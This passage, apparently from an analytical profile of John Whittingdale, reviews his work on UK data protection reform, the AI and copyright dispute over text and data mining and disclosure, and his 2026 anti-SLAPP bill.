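His first answer works well for another of Peacock's examples, in which a recruitment agency uses a model to predict job applicants' sick leave from their social media posts. The agency knows who the applicants are and is processing information about them, so they are data subjects even if the model was trained on other people's data.

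It does not work for the patrol route. If the police hold nothing about a particular resident, their data does not identify him, even if the new route often brings officers to his door. Only Whittingdale's wider definition would include him, but UK GDPR requires information relating to the person. The bill did not extend this to everyone affected by a decision, and a minister's assurance in committee could not do so either, so Peacock was right that there was a gap.

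Her amendment might not have closed it, however, because she defined a decision subject as "an identifiable individual" subject to automated decision-making, which could also have excluded the unidentified resident. It is also doubtful that a patrol route has a "similarly significant" effect on each person who lives along it. Even if it does, a police force cannot send a notice to everyone who might walk down a street. Rights designed for individuals are poorly suited to decisions about places, and a duty to publish and justify the method would probably protect people better. Whittingdale denied that there was a problem, though he could have made this argument or relied on equality law, which Carol Monaghan of the Scottish National Party said already protected many of these people's interests. The committee voted the amendment down, as it did every Labour amendment put to a vote.

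Clause 11 applied only to decisions made without "meaningful" human involvement, and much of the remaining debate concerned what counted as meaningful. Peacock cited a recent court ruling about three Uber drivers who had lost their work after an automated system accused them of fraud. The court found that the human involvement was "not much more than a purely symbolic act". She wanted the ICO to publish a statutory code with examples of real review and of rubber-stamping. Whittingdale preferred ordinary guidance, which the ICO could update more easily, and thought a fixed definition might leave out decisions that ought to be covered.

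On dismissals by software, he referred to the government's AI white paper, which left each regulator to develop rules for its own field. According to the fuller transcript from Parallel Parliament, he said the regulator for sacked workers was "presumably" the employment tribunal. But a tribunal decides individual claims after the event and does not write rules for employers, so the white paper's approach offered little help in the case Peacock had raised.

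She also objected that ministers could change the safeguards themselves. The next day Whittingdale sent Collins a letter about the bill's powers to make regulations. Whittingdale (2023) wrote that ministers would have to consult the Information Commissioner first, and that a Commissioner who disliked a proposal could say so publicly. He also pointed out that both Houses would have to approve the most important regulations, though Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them.

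### The late changes

The bill returned to the full House on 29 November 2023 with many new government amendments. Chris Bryant, by then Labour's spokesman, wanted to send it back to committee. Whittingdale said most of the changes were technical, and the government won the vote.

In the speech he published as *Part 2* (2023), Whittingdale said the bill would bring economic benefits of £10.6 billion over ten years. The government's estimate in March had been £4.7 billion. He also said that a digital map of underground pipes and cables, which the bill gave a legal basis, would be worth £490 million a year. The map has little to do with personal data but could account for almost half of the £10.6 billion, if the total includes it, so the figure is weak evidence for loosening privacy rules.

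Campaigners doubted that the public would see much of the benefit. The government described the bill in its notes as "co-designed with industry, for industry", and Connected by Data complained in its *Data Policy Digest* (2023) that ministers had given little thought to its effect on the public. The Open Rights Group, which called it the "Data Grab Bill", had said in May that the consultation deliberately excluded critics. Whittingdale told MPs that he and his officials had met campaigners as well as companies.

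He gave way on the independence of the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The bill had required the ICO to get the Secretary of State's approval for its statutory codes of practice, which explain how organisations should follow the law. The Open Rights Group objected because the ICO also supervises the government's use of data. Under the amended bill, ministers could only make recommendations, which the Commissioner had to consider but could reject. Ministers could still issue a statement of priorities that the ICO had to take into account, which the group had also opposed.

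He resisted two amendments that would have tightened the rules for business. One would have extended the safeguards on automated decisions to partly automated ones. The government replied that these already had meaningful human involvement, but the court had found such involvement missing in the Uber case. The other amendment concerned a plan to make organisations keep records only of "high-risk" uses of data. Bryant wanted the law to define the term and said the ICO did too, but Whittingdale objected that the amendment would restore a "burden" the bill was trying to remove. MPs rejected it by 275 votes to 198, according to Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023).

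The most controversial addition came from the Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted banks to check benefit claimants' accounts and report signs of fraud or error, such as savings above the permitted limit. Whittingdale said that the department had overpaid £8.3 billion in 2022–23 because of fraud and error. In his opening speech, *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023), he said that the government had announced the power in a fraud plan in May 2022 and that he expected it to save about £500 million by the end of 2028–29. The predicted saving was about 6% of the overpayments in 2022–23 alone.

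Stephen Timms, the Labour chair of the Work and Pensions Committee, asked why the power included the state pension, which does not depend on a person's savings. Whittingdale answered that the government had "no intention to focus" on pensioners. He did not deny that the text allowed it to, and could not give an example when Timms asked why it might need to. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch campaigned against the power as mass surveillance of bank accounts. David Davis, a Conservative former minister, said in the debate that he knew of no other case in which the state had sought to watch people "without prior suspicion", and he asked for tighter limits. Whittingdale said that he shared the concern in principle and offered further talks. He compared the system to an alarm, because banks would flag accounts and officials could not read through people's transactions. This answer addressed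 how intrusive each check would be, but not Davis's objection to checking people whom nobody suspected.

Layla Moran, a Liberal Democrat, asked him to guarantee that the bill would not cost Britain its adequacy status. He guaranteed that the proposals contained nothing "that we believe puts data adequacy at risk". He could guarantee only what ministers believed, because the decision belonged to the Commission. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, agreed with him. Edwards had previously been the privacy regulator in New Zealand, which has adequacy under a different law. The Open Rights Group was more worried about a part of the bill that made it easier to send data on from Britain to countries with weak protection, because Europeans' data could be sent on too. It cited an estimate that losing adequacy would cost at least £1 billion in legal fees.

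### From the 2023 bill to the 2025 data Act

The bill passed the Commons that day and went to the Lords, and Lopez returned to her post in December. Peers began their detailed examination on 20 March 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, but they had not finished when Rishi Sunak called a general election in May. Governments can hurry unfinished bills through in the last days of a parliament if the opposition agrees. Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State who took over DSIT, later said that Labour had offered to do this and that the Conservatives had refused. Whittingdale did not dispute this, and said the loss of the bill was one of many reasons he regretted the timing of the election.

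Labour introduced its own bill in October 2024, and it became law in June 2025 after a long dispute over AI and copyright. When it reached the Commons, Whittingdale called it "almost identical" to his, in a debate reproduced in John Whittingdale's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*. He listed the provisions carried over from his bill, including digital identity checks, the map of pipes and cables, reform of the ICO, the retention of online data for coroners after a child's death, and the new rules on automated decisions. Labour had attacked clause 11 in opposition but kept its main design. Labour's bill did not create rights for decision subjects either, so the resident on the patrol route is no better protected than before.

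Labour left out several changes that campaigners had disliked. It dropped the ministerial statement of priorities for the ICO and kept the existing rules on record-keeping. It also removed the power over benefit claimants' bank data, though it later passed a separate Act with a version of the power that excludes the state pension. Whittingdale said he had fully supported the power, but admitted that adding it so late had ended the agreement between the parties and made his task harder.

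He particularly regretted that Labour dropped his bill's change to the rules on subject access requests. An organisation can refuse a request, or charge for it, if it is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". His bill would have changed the test to "vexatious or excessive". Whittingdale thought that firms, especially small ones, needed more protection from requests that took up huge amounts of their time, though he called the differences between the two bills "relatively minor". The Open Rights Group had argued that employers would use the "vexatious" wording to refuse awkward requests, and that gig workers relied on such requests to challenge false accusations of fraud or unfair deductions from their pay.

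In the same debate he said he was sure that the new bill posed no risk to adequacy because it was so similar to his own. The Commission had put off its decision by six months to examine the Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gave its opinion in October 2025, and on 19 December the Commission renewed Britain's status until 27 December 2031. It will review the arrangement after four years. The renewal supports Whittingdale's view of the parts that the two bills shared, including the looser rules on automated decisions, but the Commission never had to rule on the parts that Labour dropped.

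## AI, copyright and lawsuits against journalists, 2023 to 2026

The dispute that delayed the 2025 data Act was about generative AI, software that produces text, images or music on request. Developers train these systems on huge numbers of existing works, many gathered from the internet, and usually have to copy them to do so. Britain's 2014 copyright exception for text and data mining allowed such copying without the owners' permission only for non-commercial research, according to *UK Spring Budget*, by the law firm Linklaters.

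### The exception that ministers proposed and dropped

On 28 June 2022 Boris Johnson's government announced that it would extend the exception to cover mining for any purpose. Owners would still have been able to charge people for access to their works, but not to "charge extra specifically for the ability to mine them", according to the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence and IP*. A company that subscribed to a publisher's archive could have copied all of it to train a commercial product at no further cost. If the archive was free to read online, the company would have paid nothing. Owners would have had no way to opt out, which the trade body UK Music objected to in *Cross-party MPs support against copyright exception leads to key ministerial announcement*.

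George Freeman, the science minister, later explained the reasoning to MPs. He said that the EU, the United States, Japan and Singapore all had wider exceptions than Britain, and that AI companies believed British law was holding back investment. Scientists complained that they could negotiate with a university or a large publisher, but often could not find out who owned material on the internet, especially when a project drew on many owners. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, replied that no other country's exception was as wide as the British plan. The nearest was Singapore's, he said, and Singapore exported far less music than Britain.

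Whittingdale then chaired the all-party parliamentary group on intellectual property, an informal group of MPs and peers with no official powers. Freeman met the group on 31 January 2023 and told MPs the next day that the plan would not go ahead. But he and the culture minister, Julia Lopez, had already written to colleagues to stop the plan because of opposition to it, so the meeting cannot have decided the matter. In May the government confirmed that it would instead work with AI developers and copyright owners on a voluntary code of practice, according to Parallel Parliament's *Copyright* (2023). Those talks ended in early 2024 without agreement.

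Whittingdale became a minister again a week after that confirmation. He gave MPs cautious answers on 16 November 2023, which he published as *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Stuart McDonald of the Scottish National Party asked him to confirm that the government would not exempt AI data mining from copyright. He answered that copying for data mining infringed copyright unless a licence or an exception allowed it. This was accurate but did not rule out a new exception. In January 2024, after he had left office, the government told the Commons culture committee that it would not pursue a broad exception, according to Lewis Silkin's *Connected tech* (2024).

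Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, said in the same exchange that systems trained on creative works would reproduce the biases in them, and asked whether the government was considering an AI bill. Whittingdale called the point about bias "a serious one" and said that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, was studying it. He did not say whether there would be a bill. He also said that AI was already bringing considerable benefits to the creative industries, which he had discussed with AI companies at a conference in Manchester that week.

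### Whittingdale's case against the opt-out

Labour reopened the question in December 2024 with a consultation on four options. The government could leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception, or create an exception that let owners reserve their rights, supported by transparency rules. Ministers preferred the last option. Over the next five months Whittingdale, by then an opposition backbencher, repeatedly spoke against it.

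Whittingdale thought existing law already required developers to get permission. In January 2025 the Prime Minister had promised a clear and trusted copyright regime, and Whittingdale told the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, that many in the creative industries thought they already had one. He asked whether the government would consider strengthening their protection. According to John Whittingdale's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*, Kyle replied that there would not be so many court cases if the law were satisfactory. That reply was weak by itself, since people also go to court when a clear rule has been broken.

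However, owners cannot sue over copying they do not know about, and developers seldom publish full lists of what they have used. Whittingdale said in May that "in order to enforce the law, we have to know who is breaking it", and concluded that AI companies should have to disclose their sources. On 8 January (*AI*, 2025), he asked the minister Chris Bryant to legislate for this whatever the outcome of the consultation. Bryant answered that transparency was part of a package. The government was offering owners disclosure together with an exception that would weaken their rights, and Whittingdale wanted only the disclosure.

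When MPs debated the data bill in February, John Whittingdale asked for disclosure to cover the purpose of each web crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies what it finds. Newspapers want search engines to crawl their sites because many readers arrive through search results, but they may not want crawlers to take the same articles to train AI systems that compete with them. A publisher can allow one use and refuse the other only if it knows what each crawler is for. Even then, a company that used one crawler for both purposes could make publishers choose between letting it train AI on their articles and disappearing from its search results.

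In May he raised a second threat to newspapers, retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI system looks up current documents when someone asks it a question and uses them to write the answer. Whittingdale said that systems relying on old data often got things wrong, so technology companies needed live news, which was "the livelihood of the press". A list of the works used to train a system would not show whether it was consulting that morning's articles, so a disclosure rule would have to cover both training and retrieval.

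He objected to the opt-out because it "reverses the whole principle of copyright law". Owners would have to act to keep a right they already had. He preferred an opt-in, or licences that owners could grant if they wished, in keeping with his committee's view in 2013 that owners should control the use of their work. Copyright law already contains exceptions that owners cannot refuse, including one for non-commercial text and data mining, so an opt-out is less of a departure than he suggested. But those exceptions are mostly narrow, and the proposed one would have let companies build commercial products from almost any work whose owner had not objected.

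Whittingdale's stronger objection was that an opt-out would not work in practice. Websites can list unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore it, and he told MPs that AI companies were doing so. The file also protects only the site it is on, so if a novelist blocks crawlers from her own website, they can still find a pirated copy of her book elsewhere. He said that the EU's version of the opt-out did not work and could not be enforced. Bryant "completely and utterly" agreed that the government should not go ahead without a workable technical solution, and had already accepted that none was available.

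Whittingdale was less convincing about his own party's record. He said the last government had rejected the exception because it would "drive a coach and horses through copyright law". But that government had first announced the exception as its policy, without even an opt-out, and abandoned it only after the creative industries protested.

He also worried that ministers might weaken copyright to get a trade deal. On 3 April, in *Copyright Protection and AI* (2025), he asked the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, to promise that a deal to reduce American tariffs would not do so. She said the government would not do anything that did not work for creative people, but was considering "all steps". On 7 May he told the Commons that technology companies regarded copyright as a burdensome regulation. The trade deal Britain and the United States announced the next day did not change copyright.

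### What the law requires

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer and film director, had persuaded the Lords to add amendments to the bill. In February, Bryant asked Whittingdale why he supported these amendments, which changed the law, if the law was already clear and did not need changing. Whittingdale replied that they "put in clear terms what we believe the law is already".

This was not quite right, because British law did not require developers to publish what they had copied, so the disclosure rules would have been new. That does not weaken his argument, since a clear legal right can still be very hard to enforce. The amendment on compliance, which Whittingdale presented as telling companies to obey the law, would have made a larger change. It would have required AI developers with links to Britain to follow British copyright law wherever they did their copying, whereas existing copyright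 law generally applies only to copying in Britain.

The photograph agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's pictures to train an image generator, Stable Diffusion. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. It still argued that the finished model was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. In November the High Court rejected this argument because the model did not store the photographs, though the judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the point.

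Whittingdale's argument therefore did not address the reason Getty failed. Getty already had good grounds to believe that its pictures had been used. A list of sources would have confirmed this, but would not have brought foreign training under British law. The Kidron amendment on compliance might have done so, because it went beyond the existing law. Whittingdale supported the amendment, which was the right remedy for this problem, but denied that it changed the law.

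Jen Craft, a Labour MP, argued in May that the existing framework was "not fit for purpose". One of her constituents, an author, calculated that Meta had used 32 of her books, more than a million words, without her consent, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). Others had found their work in a library of pirated books or in material taken from websites. Craft said such people could do little against companies with far more money and lawyers. Much of this supports Whittingdale's view that the problem is enforcement, although disclosure alone would not give an author the money to sue Meta. But if a company copies the books abroad, Craft is right that British law itself gives the author too little protection.

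Whittingdale also relied on an American ruling of 11 February 2025, the day before his speech. He said it had found that "AI training did not constitute fair use", the rule that allows some copying without permission. Ross Intelligence had used summaries of court cases from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, to build a rival search tool for lawyers. The court rejected its fair use defence, but the judge pointed out that the tool was not generative AI, so Whittingdale's description was too broad.

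An American appeals court upheld that judgment on 29 September 2026 but distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In June 2025 two judges in California found in favour of AI developers on fair use, though one of them said that such copying would often be illegal. American law therefore remains unsettled on the question that Whittingdale thought the court had answered. These rulings do not bind British courts, and Britain has no equally broad fair use rule.

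### No duty to disclose

The government removed Kidron's amendments from the bill in the Commons. On 7 May 2025 Whittingdale backed an attempt to restore them, predicting that the government would defeat it but might have more trouble in the Lords. Ministers offered an economic assessment and a report instead. He said they would have had to produce the assessment anyway, and that the report would only cause delay while AI companies continued to copy.

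The Lords sent back weaker versions of the disclosure rule. On 22 May the Commons considered one that said ministers "may" act, and rejected it on the official ground that it affected public spending, over which the Commons has the final say. Whittingdale found this strange, because the amendment did not require ministers to spend anything. He also dismissed the fear that enforcing copyright would drive away investment. He said technology companies had made similar threats about earlier laws and had never carried them out, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). He weighed that risk against the 2.4 million people who worked in the creative industries. But companies can train their models elsewhere without leaving Britain, so their staying does not prove him right.

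The two Houses agreed on the bill on 11 June. The resulting Act does not require AI companies to disclose anything. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it gave ministers nine months to publish the economic assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI, including disclosure, licensing and enforcement.

That November, Whittingdale met British AI companies that had agreed licences with publishers and other owners. In *Sir John Whittingdale MP poses question about UK-based AI firms* (2025), he asked Nandy to meet them "rather than just talking to big tech". She said that ministers were already meeting a full range of companies, and that private deals did not remove the need for licensing and transparency rules. The companies' existence supported his claim that developers could pay for what they used, but did not show that anyone could license enough material to train the largest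 general-purpose models.

By then the government was retreating from the opt-out. Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle, told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that it was "not a terribly popular preferred option", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In March the Lords Communications and Digital Committee came close to Whittingdale's position. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026) explains that the committee found the copyright framework was not outdated, and blamed the threat to creators on unlicensed use and poor transparency. The committee wanted ministers to rule out the opt-out and require more detailed disclosure than the EU does, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026).

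On 18 March Kendall announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option", Paterson reported in *AI copyright opt-out scrapped as UK Government seeks more time for reform* (2026). This met Whittingdale's main objection, but it did not give owners the disclosure he had asked for, and ministers had not ruled the exception out for good. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, complained that the government had still not said what regulation it intended. In her letter, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026), she added that it was unclear which minister was in charge of the subject.

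When Whittingdale has discussed AI, he has mostly been concerned with who owns the material it uses and how its decisions affect people. None of his speeches and questions described here deals with risks from more advanced AI, such as systems that people could no longer control.

### The bill on abusive lawsuits

After his re-election in 2024, Whittingdale joined the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee. In 2026 he won a place in the ballot that gives backbenchers time for their own bills, and used it to propose a law against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which are meant to silence people who speak out on matters of public interest. A 2023 law allows courts to dismiss SLAPPs early, but only in cases about economic crime.

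Whittingdale's bill in the UK Parliament, the *Strategic Litigation Against Public Participation (No. 2) Bill*, sets three conditions for a SLAPP. The claim must concern something the defendant expressed on any matter of public interest. The claimant's behaviour must reasonably suggest that it restrains the defendant's freedom of expression, or is meant to. It must also suggest that the claimant intends to cause harm beyond that of properly conducted litigation, such as excessive expense or distress.

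A judge could then strike out the claim before trial if the claimant had not shown that it would probably succeed, and if the public interest favoured ending it. Defendants would not pay the claimant's costs unless their own misconduct justified it. Section 40 had offered similar protection only to newspapers that joined an approved regulator.

The government backed the bill on 27 November, when it passed its second reading unopposed. Supporters said it would also protect academics, environmental campaigners and victims of sexual abuse, according to Rose (2026), in *Minister backs anti-SLAPPs bill and says SRA "must play its part"*. Whittingdale said the bill would not end SLAPPs and called for further action on law firms that charge vast fees or accept clients who plainly want to suppress free speech.

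Dan Neidle (2026), a tax campaigner who used the 2023 law to defeat a libel claim, welcomed the bill but predicted that it would not work. He thought that a claimant with a careful lawyer would avoid the behaviour the test describes. His own case cost £146,644, which he recovered. Inforrm's *SLAPPs* (2026) warned that the bill could also harm people with good claims, who could lose them early because they had to prove so much. It added that many journalists give up after a threatening letter, before there is any claim for a judge to strike out. A reliable way to defeat such claims would make the letters less frightening, but only if defendants could afford to use it.
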